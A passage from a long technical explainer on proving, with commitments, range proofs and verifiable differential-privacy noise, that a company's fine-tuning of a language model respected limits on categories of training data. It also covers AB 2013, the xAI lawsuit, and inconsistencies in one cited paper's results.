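|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Medical | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the first step uses examples 1 and 3, then e₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and M e₁ = (1, 1). If the second uses examples 3 and 4, then e₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) and M e₂ is also (1, 1). The epoch's total is (2, 2). With γ = (3, 1), the general count is within its limit, but the medical count is over its limit because the list's only medical example, example 3, is used twice.

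Akgül and colleagues say they prove this condition using commitments to the selection vectors. Written out in full, the insurer's vectors would have 200,000 entries per step, or 625 million per epoch, nearly all of them 0. Marking the category of each of the 64 drawn examples gives the same totals with far fewer numbers, provided no example appears twice in a batch.

### Why a limit needs a range proof

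In the toy group, a count of 12 is indistinguishable from a count of 1, because 2¹² and 2¹ both leave a remainder of 2. A company that had used 12 medical items could compute its commitment correctly and then open it as 1. In a real group, the count would wrap around only at about 2²⁵², which no training run will reach.

Negative numbers are the practical problem. In a group of order q, −500 and q − 500 are the same exponent, so the commitment by itself cannot show whether a number is small and positive or has gone below zero. This matters for limits because the natural way to prove that a count c is at most 10,000 is to show that 10,000 − c is not negative. Anyone can compute a commitment to that difference from the public limit and the committed total:

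g^10000 / T = g^(10000 − c) · h^(−r)

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) uses this step to show that a hidden value is below a public cap. A range proof must then show that the hidden difference is a small non-negative number.

A simple range proof splits the number into binary digits. If the epoch used 9,700 medical items, the difference is

300 = 256 + 32 + 8 + 4

The company commits to 16 binary digits, proves that each is 0 or 1, and proves that together they make up the number in the commitment. Sixteen binary digits can represent any whole number from 0 to 65,535. If the company had used 10,500 items, the difference would be q − 500, which has about 252 binary digits and so can't be represented with 16.

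The range proof still needs the checks on the marks. If the count c could be negative, 10,000 − c would still be small and positive, and the proof would pass. The checks show that every mark is 0 or 1, so c cannot be negative. Together with the range proof, they give 0 ≤ c ≤ 10,000.

Bünz and colleagues' Bulletproofs make range proofs short. For a number of n binary digits, the proof has

2 · log₂(n) + 9

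elements and needs no trusted setup. At 32 bytes per element, the insurer's 16-digit proof takes up 544 bytes. For 64 digits, implementations come to between 576 and 688 bytes, according to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, and the original Bulletproofs paper reported a checking time of 3.9 milliseconds. If the company keeps the counter inside the training proof, as Akgül and colleagues do, the digits are just a few more constraints there. A separate range proof is useful when the regulator wants to test a published total after the run.

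Bitcoin exchanges have a similar need when they prove that they can repay their customers. An exchange could make its debts look smaller by inventing customers with negative balances. A protocol called Provisions prevents this with range proofs, which take up more than 13 gigabytes for an exchange with two million customers. Bünz and colleagues calculate that a single combined Bulletproof would take up less than 2 kilobytes.

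### A limit, a total or a ratio

The company can give the regulator three kinds of answer from the same committed counts. Here T is the commitment to the medical count and N is the commitment to the count of all items.

| | The company sends | The auditor computes | The auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | A range proof | g^10000 / T | At most 10,000 medical items |
| Opened total | The count and the summed blinding value | g^9700 · h^r, to compare with T | Exactly 9,700 medical items |
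| Ratio | A range proof | N / T²⁰ | At most 5% medical items |

A proof that the limit holds does not reveal any count to the regulator. If the regulator later decides that 9,800 would have been a better limit than the one in the manifest, the company can use the same T to prove that the new limit holds, without changing the training proof.

To open a total, the company reveals the count and the sum of the blinding values from all 3,125 steps. The verifier multiplies the individual commitments and compares the product with a commitment to the announced total, as Biswas and Cormode's verifier does. The company has to store its blinding values, or at least their sum, because it can't prove the total without that sum. It should think carefully before opening a total, since even a correct one can reveal something about the examples behind it.

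For a ratio, the company has to show that the medical count m is at most 5% of the full count n. Fractions are awkward to prove, so it rearranges the claim:

m/n ≤ 1/20
20m ≤ n
n − 20m ≥ 0

Pedersen's scheme also allows multiplication by a known constant, because raising a commitment to the power 20 multiplies both the count and the blinding value by 20. With T = g^m · h^r and N = g^n · h^s, the auditor computes

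N / T²⁰ = g^(n − 20m) · h^(s − 20r)

and the company gives a range proof for the number inside. With 9,700 medical items out of 200,000, that number is 6,000. With 10,500 it would be −10,000 and the range proof would be impossible. For any other limit a/b, the number to prove non-negative is a·n − b·m. *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (2010) relies on the same two operations, adding and multiplying by a known factor, to work with electricity readings that the customer keeps secret.

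When the full count is public, a ratio adds no information. For 3,125 batches of 64, or 200,000 items, "at most 5%" is the same claim as "at most 10,000". Ratios are useful when both totals are hidden. For instance, the company could show that one hospital supplied no more than half of its medical items without revealing either number.

The company can also prove an exact share. If m is exactly 4.85% of n, then 97n − 2,000m is zero, so the g term disappears from the combined commitment and the company only has to reveal the remaining blinding value. This is rarely a good idea for large totals, because an exact fraction of two eight- or nine-digit numbers usually can't be simplified much, so publishing it would nearly reveal both totals.

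This works only for categories that had a counter during the run. Suppose the regulator asks afterwards how many items mentioned mental illness, and that category had no counter. Querying the committed list, as in the ZkAudit system that Allen and colleagues describe, would show how many such records the insurer had, but not how often it trained on them. With private sampling, the insurer can still work out the second number, because its committed secret and the public random value determine every draw. It can repeat the draws in a new proof, look up the labels and count the matches, without proving the training again.

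### Items or tokens

Akgül and colleagues set each limit in items and in tokens.

| Category | Items per epoch | Tokens per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| General | 12,000 | 16.0 million |
| Safety | 1,800 | 2.4 million |
| Medical | 600 | 0.8 million |
| Finance | 900 | 1.2 million |
| Telemetry | 300 | 0.4 million |

In every row, the token limit is about 1,333 times the item limit, so the token limits look like the item limits multiplied by a single average length. They restrict the company further only if the items in a category average more than 1,333 tokens. For example, 600 medical items of the maximum length, 2,048 tokens, would contain 1.2 million tokens and exceed the limit of 0.8 million.

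Counting tokens instead of items can give a very different answer. Suppose the insurer's 10,000 medical items are long case histories of 2,048 tokens each, and the other 190,000 items are short letters of 300 tokens each. The medical items make up 5% of the items but 26% of the tokens (20.5 million of 77.5 million). A company could also join short medical records in groups of ten, making each group one training example. This would cut the item count by nine tenths, though the model would be trained on the same text.

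A token limit has the opposite weakness, because a budget of 0.8 million tokens has room for 16,000 notes of 50 tokens, each possibly about a different patient. Token counts better measure how much medical text the model learned from, and item counts are closer to the number of people involved, so a regulator who cares about both should ask for both limits. If one patient can have many records, neither count gives the number of patients, and the company would need to include a patient ID in each leaf to count them.

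To count tokens, the company multiplies each mark by the example's length before adding. This requires changing the published condition, because Akgül and colleagues define M as a table of zeros and ones, which can only count items. Replacing each 1 in M with the example's length makes the sum a token count.

The company also has to multiply the hidden mark by the hidden length inside the proof, since a Pedersen commitment can only be multiplied by a known number. The proof should derive the length from the text in the leaf, because the company could understate a length taken from a label. The manifest has to specify which tokens count. Padding should not count. Many fine-tuning programs compute the loss only on the answer, so a long medical question with a one-word answer could count as 2,000 tokens or as one, depending on whether the question's tokens are included.

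For a token ratio, both totals are usually hidden. If m = 12.9 million medical tokens out of n = 270 million tokens, then n − 20m is 12 million, which is positive, so the medical share is below 5%. An epoch of 200,000 full-length examples has 410 million tokens, a number that fits in 29 bits, so a 32-bit range proof is enough.

### Correct proofs of the wrong count

The company could run the counter on different examples from the ones in the training batch, just as it could with a membership proof. For example, it could prove a count of zero medical examples for 64 general items while it trained on a batch with three medical ones. To prevent this, the category number in the counter's equations has to come from the same hidden leaf as the text used to compute the gradient.

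If the counter has its own proof, that proof and the proof of training must refer to the same commitment. Cryptographers call this approach commit-and-prove. Melissaris and colleagues use it to define the security of their proof of training, and *Artemis* (2024) is an attempt to make such proofs efficient. A detached counter looks normal from the outside and can be detected only by comparing it with real batches, so the company should open the counter for every window it opens. An auditor who sees the labels of those 1,600 items can then count the medical ones and compare the result with the counter.

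**Repeated examples.** A medical record that the company uses in twenty different steps correctly adds 20 to the counter. But a record that appears 64 times in one batch would add only 1, because the selection vector has only a 0 or a 1 for each example. With independent draws from 200,000 examples, about 1% of honest batches contain a repeat, so the count would be about 31 items too low per epoch. A company that could choose its batches might hide far more.

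Marking each drawn example separately avoids the problem. The auditor can also check for it without seeing any category's count. Multiplying the commitments of all the categories gives a commitment to the total count, and the company reveals the combined blinding value so that the auditor can check that total. If the categories don't overlap, the total for an epoch must be exactly 200,000, and a smaller number means some uses weren't counted.

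Even a correct count is the same for 10,000 different records as for 500 records used twenty times each. To limit how often the company trains on one patient's file, the regulator needs either a proof that the company made one full pass over a list without duplicates or a separate limit on repeats.

Akgül and colleagues sort their test examples by subject, formality and length, so an example can be medical, formal and long. The rule that each example is marked in exactly one category then has to apply separately to each of the three groups of categories. Adding up all the counters would give three times the number of examples.

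Overlap within a group is harder to handle. A letter about the bill for an operation is both medical and financial. If the rule allows only one mark, a company close to its medical limit will want to mark the letter as financial. The manifest can set medical as the priority in advance, or it can allow both marks and require each to match its own tag in the leaf.

If an item can carry both marks, adding the two totals may count some items twice. With 9,700 medical and 12,000 finance items, the number of sensitive items could be anything from 12,000 to 21,700. To correct for the overlap, the company also commits to a count of items that carry both marks. The auditor multiplies the medical and finance commitments and divides by this third one, which gives a commitment to the number of items in at least one of the two categories. The company can then prove a limit on that number or open the commitment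 to reveal it.

A limit per epoch barely constrains a company that can choose how long an epoch is or how many there are. Three epochs at 10,000 medical items each allow 30,000 items, and shortening epochs from 3,000 steps to 1,000 would reset the counter three times as often. The manifest should fix the number of steps per epoch and add a limit for the whole run. The run limit needs no new counter, because the product of the epoch commitments is a commitment to the run's total.

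The count can also shrink legitimately if the company removes some records after training. Akgül and colleagues have the company subtract those records from the counters and repeat the affected steps without them. The auditor should insist on the repeated steps, because dividing one commitment by another lowers the count but doesn't change the weights.

If the list contains 10,000 medical items and the company makes one full pass, it cannot exceed a limit of 20,000, so proving that it stayed within the limit is no evidence of restraint. Akgül and colleagues report no violations in any run, but some categories came much closer to their limits than others. The general and long categories tended to reach their limits, the safety category stayed at around 70 to 80% of its limit, and telemetry stayed well below its limit by design. A broken telemetry counter might therefore have passed too. A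 better test of an implementation is to exceed a limit by one item on purpose and see whether the proof fails.

For a real run, the auditor can compare the limit with the number of medical items on the list, which the company can count once when it commits to the data. The auditor can also ask for proof that the epoch's count was at least, say, 8,000. The company computes a commitment to c − 8,000 and gives a range proof for it, so the regulator learns that the limit was reasonably close to the total without learning the total itself.

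If the limit is too tight, an honest company could draw one medical item too many and be unable to prove the epoch. With independent draws from a list with 9,600 medical items, the count has a standard deviation of about 96 and would stay below 10,000 in all but about one epoch in 70,000. The company could instead declare in its manifest that the sampler skips medical items once the counter is full and takes the next number from the seed. The proof would then have to cover the skipping as well, or the company could drop any example it liked and claim the sampler had skipped it.

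## Deciding which counts a regulator sees

The insurer can prove that a count is within a limit, reveal a total or show a ratio, and someone has to decide which the regulator sees. The main disclosure laws in force require a simpler published description of the training data, in words and rough numbers.

### What the law asks for

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers the kinds of content, the names of large public datasets, the web domains the company scraped most, and any licensed, user or synthetic data. For text, the company picks one of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The insurer's 200,000 examples contain at most 410 million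 tokens, so the insurer would pick the lowest band. It probably doesn't have to publish a summary, because under the Commission's guidelines a company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

California's AB 2013 is more likely to apply. The law, as reproduced in *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* from AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a generative AI system for public use and counts fine-tuning as training. If the insurer offers its model to Californians, it must post documentation on its website before the release and before each update that materially changes how the model works. The law also counts testing and validation as training, so the documentation must cover the validation data that Akgül and colleagues' proofs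 leave out.

The law lists twelve items, and AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* gives their current wording. The table compares the items with what the insurer could prove.

| The company must state | What it could prove |
|---|---|
| The number of data points, "which may be in general ranges" | That a committed total lies in the stated range |
| Whether the data includes personal information, aggregate consumer information or protected works, whether the company bought or licensed it, and whether it used synthetic data | For each tag, that the count is zero or at least one |
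| The sources or owners, and the types of data | That every example has one of the published labels |
| The period of collection | That every hidden date lies in the period, if the leaves contain dates |
| Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose | Which program the label names, but not the purpose |
| The dates of first use | That this training run began after a certain date |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Nothing |

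A counter therefore fits the numerical item and the yes-or-no items best. Even for these, the answers depend on accurate tags, and a tag can't settle the legal question of whether copyright protects a given text. The law also requires the number of data points in the datasets, which is the length of the list, whereas a training counter adds up uses. The two numbers match after one full pass, but after three the counter's total is three times the length of the list.

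California's legislators loosened the requirement for exact figures while drafting the law. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an early version asked for sample values and the number of data points, allowing estimates only for datasets that keep changing. A later analysis for the California Senate describes a version that allows ranges. A range proof fits that wording well, but neither the California law nor the EU's template mentions cryptographic proofs, and no regulator appears to accept one in place of the published summary. For now, the insurer would still have to publish the summary, and could offer the proof as evidence of the summary's accuracy.

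### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. In its complaint, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and said that training datasets are valuable because they are not public. It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak, and that the law's terms are too vague.

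On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints extracts from his ruling. In them, he treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He gives the example of a customer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data. California therefore has to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win under this test but did not find it likely, and he left open whether high-level summaries are of much use to consumers.

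Two of xAI's complaints about vagueness matter to anyone building a counter. The first is that the law does not define "data point". This did not trouble Judge Bernal at such an early stage, but a counter needs a definite unit, and a joined file of ten medical records could be one data point or ten. xAI also asked whether a company must document systems that it licensed from others or adapted. The judge did not decide this because xAI had not shown that it had any such systems. The insurer does have one, because it started from someone else's open model.

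xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. As Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI wants the court to apply the strictest constitutional test and argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not named a specific trade secret it would have to publish. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. A ruling could reach well beyond training data, since according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts worry that it could undo other disclosure laws too.

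Proofs about hidden counts would remove only part of this conflict. A company could use them instead of disclosing sizes and shares it considers sensitive, but AB 2013 requires it to state the sources or owners of the data in words.

### How exact totals expose records

A regulator that sees only totals can still learn about an individual patient. Suppose the insurer trained on 600 medical items and opens that total. It later opens the total without one hospital, which is 599, so that hospital supplied exactly one item. If the insurer also opens the number of items that mention mental illness, and it is 41 with the hospital and 40 without it, then the hospital's one item mentions mental illness. Anyone who knows which patient's claim came from that hospital now knows something about that patient's health, even though each opened total covered at least 40 items.

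The commitments make this inference more reliable because the company has proved that both totals are exact. In ordinary statistics, a difference of one between two totals could be a typing error or a late correction.

Small categories are risky even without a second total, because a count of 1 describes a single record. A larger count can reveal just as much if it covers a whole group. If a clinic supplied seven records and all seven mention HIV, the count reveals everyone's diagnosis. Withholding the count for a sensitive category does not help if readers can calculate it from the others. If they know that an epoch has 200,000 items and the company opens the counts for four of its five categories, they can find the fifth by subtraction.

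Repeated openings can also expose individual records. If the insurer updates its model every month and opens the medical total each time, a rise from 600 to 601 reveals what a single new record contains. Overlapping totals can do this too, even when no single total looks dangerous. Suppose each of three records, A, B and C, may or may not have a certain tag. If the company opens a count of 1 for A and B together, 1 for B and C, and 2 for A and C, then A and C have the tag and B does not. Biswas and Cormode point to research that reconstructed individuals' data from population statistics with this kind of reasoning.

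Training can produce unusually many overlapping totals. Under public sampling, everyone knows which entries were in each batch. If the company also opened the medical count after every step, each batch would give an equation for the hidden tags of 64 known entries. An epoch has 3,125 batches, so 64 epochs with fresh shuffles would give as many equations as the list has entries. Fewer equations would probably be enough, because every tag is 0 or 1. Private sampling prevents this attack because nobody outside the company knows which entries belong in which equation.

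A regulator may also know things that the company can't predict. It may have read the inspected examples, or have the hospitals' reports of what they sold. If ten hospitals train a model together, any nine can pool their figures and subtract them from the joint total to learn the tenth's. An auditor who knows the tags of 599 out of 600 items needs only one total to learn the last tag.

### Rules for opening totals

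The simplest protection is for the company and the regulator to agree on the counters before training and list them in the manifest, along with the totals the company will open. They can then use routine linear algebra to check whether adding or subtracting any of these totals gives the count for a small group. If the regulator asks for another category after the run, its total has to pass the same check in combination with all the totals already opened. An agreed list also prevents the company from opening only the totals that make it look good.

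Next, the manifest can set a minimum size, such as ten patients, below which the company won't open a count. The rule has to apply to differences between counts as well, because 600 and 599 both pass, but subtracting one from the other could isolate a single patient. The minimum should apply to the number of patients rather than the number of times their records are used, since one record used twenty times would otherwise pass as a group of twenty. Anyone who knows the overall total and all the other categories can calculate a single withheld count, so the company has to withhold a second one or merge the small category with a neighbour. The company can use a range proof to show that a withheld count is below the minimum.

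The number of openings also needs a limit, such as one per category for each run. The limit has to apply to all regulators together, because they can share what they learn. Anyone who receives an opening can pass it on and convince others that the count is correct, so a company that opens a count for one regulator should assume that others will see it. If the public log records each opening but not the count, later auditors can see how many openings are left.

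In many cases, the company can prove a limit on a count instead of revealing the count itself. For example, "at most 600 medical items" and "at most 599 without this hospital" can both be true whether the hospital supplied no items or 200. Repeated limits reveal more. A regulator that knows the count is between 0 and 600 and can ask about any limit can find the exact count with at most ten yes-or-no answers, by halving the remaining range each time. The manifest should therefore fix the limits as well as the counters, and keep upper and lower limits well apart.

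These rules depend on a guess about what outsiders know. When a number has to be published, or updated often, adding noise to it gives protection that does not depend on this guess.

### Why noise invites cheating

Differential privacy compares two datasets, X and X′, that differ in one record. If M is the procedure that publishes a noisy count, then for any set T of possible results,

Pr[M(X) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ T] + δ

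The privacy parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small probability that the limit fails. Ignoring δ, with ε = 1 a result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. Someone who was 50% sure that a record was in the data could become at most about 73% sure after seeing the result, however much they knew about the other records.

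But noise also gives a dishonest company an excuse. If the insurer used 640 medical items and published 600, it could claim that the noise was −40. The regulator can't ask to see the noise, because subtracting it would reveal the exact count. Biswas and Cormode call the randomness a "convenient smokescreen", and give the example of a vote on pizza toppings in which a corrupt organiser drops some votes and blames the discrepancy on noise. Honest publishers also face complaints about noise. Alabama sued in 2021 over the noise in the American census, saying that it made the figures inaccurate.

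### Noise from private bits and public coins

Their solution builds the noise from many coin flips, each of which depends on both the company and the auditor. For the insurer, it would work as follows.

1. The company picks a list of private bits v₁, v₂, … and publishes a Pedersen commitment to each. It proves that every committed value is 0 or 1 without showing which.
2. The company and the auditor then flip a public coin bⱼ for each private bit. Each of them commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and they add the two modulo q. The coin is 0 if the sum is in the lower half of the possible values and 1 if it is in the upper half.
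3. Where the public coin is 1, the company flips its private bit, so 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0. Where the coin is 0, the bit stays as it was.
4. The company adds up the resulting bits, adds this noise to the medical count, and publishes the sum y with a combined blinding value z.
5. The auditor makes the same changes to the commitments. Where the public coin is 1, it replaces the commitment c with g/c, which is a commitment to the flipped bit. It then multiplies all of these by the commitment to the medical count and checks that the product equals g^y · h^z.

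As with the two-part seed for sampling, the company cannot steer the noise and the auditor cannot see it. If the company set every private bit to 0 to lower the count, the public coins would still flip about half of the bits. The auditor could then read the noise from the coins, so the company would only weaken the privacy of its own records. The proof in step 1 is also needed, because without it the company could commit to 500 in place of a bit and shift the published count by hundreds.

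The toy group from the section on counting, with g = 2, h = 3 and remainders after division by 23, shows the check at work. There, a total of 5 medical items had the commitment 8 and the blinding value 8. The company adds two coins:

private bit 1, blinding value 2: 2¹ · 3² = 18; the public coin is 0, so it stays 18
private bit 0, blinding value 4: 2⁰ · 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12; the public coin is 1, so it becomes 2/12, which is 4

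Dividing 2 by 12 gives 4 here because 4 · 12 = 48, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. Both bits are 1, so the company publishes y = 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The product of the commitments is 8 · 18 · 4 = 576, which leaves a remainder of 1. The company computes the blinding value z = 8 + 2 − 4 = 6. The auditor accepts because 2⁷ · 3⁶ also leaves a remainder of 1.

The minus sign is needed because flipping a committed bit also reverses the sign of its blinding value. The paper's formula for z instead adds all the blinding values. In the example this would give z = 14, and 2⁷ · 3¹⁴ leaves a remainder of 6, so the auditor would reject an honest company. Anyone who implements the protocol has to subtract the blinding values of the flipped bits.

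Using the committed total from the training proof also ties the noisy count to the training run. Otherwise the company could add correctly generated noise to a false count.

A company that dislikes the outcome can still quit after it has seen the public coins. Biswas and Cormode do not count this as a security failure, because everyone notices that the company quit and ignores the result. A regulator should be stricter, because a company that could restart would need about 44 attempts on average to get noise at least two standard deviations below the mean, which is enough to hide a substantial excess. A single beacon value, fixed in the manifest and published after the company has committed to its bits, could replace the live coin flips, so that the company would have nothing to restart.

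### How many coins

The required number of coins, n, follows from Biswas and Cormode's formula:

ε = 10 · √(ln(2/δ) / n), so n = 100 · ln(2/δ) / ε²

For ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, ln(2,000,000) is about 14.51, so the company needs 1,451 coins. On average 725.5 of them come up 1, and the auditor subtracts this known average from the published sum. What remains is the true count plus noise with a standard deviation of

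√1,451 / 2 ≈ 19

Halving ε takes four times as many coins and doubles the standard deviation.

The measured computing time is modest. In Biswas and Cormode's test on an eight-core Apple M1 computer, the public coin flips took 5.0 seconds and the final check 0.26 seconds, on top of 13.3 seconds for the proofs about the private bits. It is unclear how many coins this involved. The paper lists the timings under ε = 1.25 and δ = 1/1,024, for which its formula gives about 488 coins. But the paper also reports 262,144 coins for ε = 0.88, where the formula gives only about 985. The insurer's 1,451 coins would take about a tenth of a second if the timings are for 262,144 coins, or a little under a minute if they are for 488.

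Those figures are for the faster of the two kinds of group that the researchers tried. The basic operation took 35 microseconds in that group and 328 microseconds on an elliptic curve, which the insurer would use for 32-byte commitments. The whole exchange would still take under ten minutes if it ran nine times slower. By comparison, proving a single training step took about 18 seconds in Akgül and colleagues' tests, and an epoch has thousands of steps.

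### What the noise does to a limit of 600

Akgül and colleagues set a limit of 600 medical text items per epoch. With a standard deviation of 19, a noisy count of 600 is consistent, at the 95% level, with true counts from about 563 to 637. A company that used exactly 600 items, the maximum allowed, would appear to exceed the limit about half the time. To be 95% confident of compliance from the noisy count alone, a regulator would have to require a noisy count of 568 or less, which would penalise honest companies for randomness.

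The range proof avoids this because it uses the exact committed count. The company should prove that the exact count meets the limit, and add noise only to the number it publishes. The proof and the noisy number together do not strictly satisfy differential privacy, because a single record can determine whether the proof is possible. If there is only one limit and it is fixed in advance, this reveals little unless someone already knows that the count is right at the limit.

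The same noise matters much less for bigger counts. An error of 37 either way is less than half a percent of the insurer's limit of 10,000. For a category of 15 records, the noisy figure would be almost useless, which is how the protection is supposed to work.

Publishing the same count again with fresh noise weakens the protection. The noise in the average of 100 such releases has a standard deviation of 1.9, so the company should draw the noise once and repeat the published figure. Monthly counts change, and a record that stays in the collection is included in all of them. The simplest way to keep the total privacy loss for a year at ε = 1 is to give each month a twelfth of it. If δ is divided the same way, each release needs about 245,000 coins and its noise has a standard deviation of about 247, so a yearly figure would usually be better.

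The figure of 1,451 coins also assumes that removing a record changes the count by at most 1. This holds for a single full pass if each patient has one record. But if the company can use a record 20 times, removing it may lower the count by 20, and the noise has to hide that larger change. By the standard rule for protecting groups, this takes about 740,000 coins and gives a standard deviation of about 430, so a noisy count of 600 would be almost useless. Independent draws put no limit on the number of uses, and in an epoch of 200,000 draws, the record drawn most often typically comes up about eight times. The manifest would need to limit repeats before anyone could choose the right amount of noise.

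Keeping the 1,451 coins and counting each one as 20 can fail to hide a record. The published sum is then the true count plus a multiple of 20, so anyone can divide it by 20 and get the true count's remainder. If removing a record that the company used three times changes that remainder, the noise doesn't hide the change at all.

Token counts are harder still, because one long record can add 2,048 tokens. If each coin added at most one token of noise, nearly ten billion coins would be needed. If tokens are instead counted in blocks of 256, rounded up for each record, a record used once adds at most eight blocks, and about 112,000 coins are enough. The standard deviation is then about 43,000 tokens, or 5% of Akgül and colleagues' medical limit of 0.8 million.

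When several organisations publish a joint count, they also have to decide who adds the noise. In Biswas and Cormode's protocol for several servers, each server adds a full share, because the others might collude and leave theirs out. If ten hospitals did this, the standard deviation of the joint count would rise from 19 to 60. Sabater and colleagues avoid most of this increase. Pairs of participants agree on random numbers that one adds and the other subtracts, which masks each hospital's figure but cancels in the total. Each participant then adds only a small amount of noise that does not cancel. With ten honest hospitals and strong enough masks, the variance of the result is 10/9 of what a single trusted organiser would need, or a standard deviation of about 20 here. The participants also prove that they drew their noise from the right distribution.

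## What such proofs cost and what has been built

Range proofs and noisy counts take seconds or minutes to produce. Nearly all of the insurer's work would be proving the training steps, so the scheme is practical only if a single step can be proved quickly. Akgül and colleagues report times for a design that covers hidden batches, category limits and the fine-tuning of a language model. None of the other systems below combines all three, so it matters how far these times can be trusted.

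### The experiments on the five-stage design

Akgül and colleagues fine-tuned on two main collections, one of 200,000 English instruction-response pairs and one of 120,000 pairs, 60% English and 40% Chinese. They added 15,000 safety examples and the 5,000 synthetic sensor readings. By default, a run made one pass in batches of 64, with each example padded to 2,048 tokens, and the results are averages over three random seeds. They measured the step times on a server with up to four graphics processors (GPUs), each with 80 GB of memory.

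The main setting they varied was the rank of the adapters. A layer with an adapter computes

y = (W + BA)x

where W is the frozen weight matrix and training changes only B and A. At rank r, B has r columns and A has r rows. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains 4.2 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter has 8 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 32,768. The proof still has to follow the computation through the frozen weights, but it needs to check the optimizer's work only for the small matrices.

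| Setting | Time to prove a step | Size of step proof | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 4 | 12.2 s | 205 KB | 2.5% |
| Rank 8 | 16.8 s | 220 KB | 2.2% |
| Rank 8, private sampling | 17.9 s | 238 KB | 2.2% |
| Rank 8, 4,096 tokens | 40.0 s | 228 KB | 2.0% |
| Rank 16 | 31.2 s | 236 KB | 2.9% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the last column compares each run with ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing ordinary computer arithmetic with a version that is easier to prove reduces quality slightly. At rank 8, an automatic judge preferred the answers of the model trained this way in 49.6% of comparisons.

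Checking a step proof took 7.6 milliseconds. The proof for an epoch was 2.6 MB and took 132 milliseconds to check, and the final proof was 4.1 MB and took 181 milliseconds. With a second type of proof system, the final proof was slightly faster to check, at 169 milliseconds, but larger, at 5.7 MB.

With private sampling, proving the insurer's 3,125 steps one after another would take

3,125 × 17.9 s ≈ 55,900 s ≈ 15.5 hours

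and public sampling would save about an hour. The company can prove different steps on different machines once it has recorded their inputs and outputs, so four servers would finish in under four hours. Combining the proofs adds little, since Akgül and colleagues combined 10,000 step proofs in 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume in their own estimates, four GPUs for 15.5 hours would cost $124. If these times are right, price is no obstacle for the insurer.

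### Figures that do not fit together

Several of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. An epoch of 10,000 steps would use 640,000 examples, but the listed collections contain only 340,000 in total. The plan to open every tenth epoch makes no sense for a run with one epoch.

The category limits are a bigger problem. They total 15,600 items per epoch (12,000 + 1,800 + 600 + 900 + 300), enough for 244 batches. A full pass over 200,000 pairs is almost 13 times that total, yet Akgül and colleagues report no violations. The limits may have applied only to a separate test collection, whose size the paper does not give, or "epoch" in that table may mean a much shorter stretch of training. Either way, the quota results don't show that the system can enforce limits over a run like the insurer's.

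Akgül and colleagues also make smaller errors. They say that proving time per trainable weight was nearly constant across ranks, but the table above gives 3.1 seconds per unit of rank at rank 4 and 2.0 at rank 16. They also say that loosening one approximation across its tested range cut proving time by 10.8%, but their table shows a cut of about 20%. The 10.8% figure roughly matches the change from the default setting to the loosest one.

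The speed that Akgül and colleagues report is surprising. Liang and colleagues, whose system proves only the forward pass (the computation of a model's predictions), estimate 15.7 seconds for 512 tokens on their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. Akgül and colleagues report about the same time for a batch of 64 padded examples, which has 131,072 tokens, or 256 times as many. Their proof also covers the gradients and the optimizer. They used at most four GPUs, while Liang and colleagues used one. Skipping the padding would narrow the gap, but even if the average example filled a tenth of its space, the batch would have 26 times as many tokens as Liang and colleagues' test.

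The default number format keeps 14 binary digits after the point, so the smallest positive number it can represent is 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, keeps a running average of each gradient's square and divides the update by the square root of that average. In this format, the square of any gradient smaller than about 0.005 rounds to zero, as does the constant of 0.00000001 that AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero. The software may have used a finer format for these values, but the paper does not describe one.

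The most serious problem is that the proof may accept errors larger than the weight updates it checks. As the method is written, each updated weight may differ from its correct value by the sum of two error allowances, one of which is 0.003 by default. AdamW typically changes a weight by about the learning rate at each step. The paper gives no learning rate, but adapter training commonly uses 0.0001 to 0.0003.

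The company could train on a scraped batch and write its proof about a listed one. Each batch would move a weight by about 0.0003 at most, so the two results would differ by no more than about 0.0006, well within the allowance. The proof would pass even though the listed examples were not used in the update. The company could also use the full allowance at every step. Over 3,125 steps, that could move a weight more than 9 units from its correct value, and adapter weights are usually well below 1. This contradicts the argument by Akgül and colleagues that nobody can exploit the tolerances because the proof enforces them at every step.

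The paper names neither the base model nor the proof system. It says that build files and checking scripts are published, but doesn't link to them. The five-stage design is still useful as a plan, and its parts are standard, but nobody should plan around the 16.8-second figure until someone reproduces it on a named model. An auditor who receives an implementation should first ask how far a weight may deviate from its exact value, and then try to pass off a forbidden batch as a listed one.

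### What other systems prove about the data

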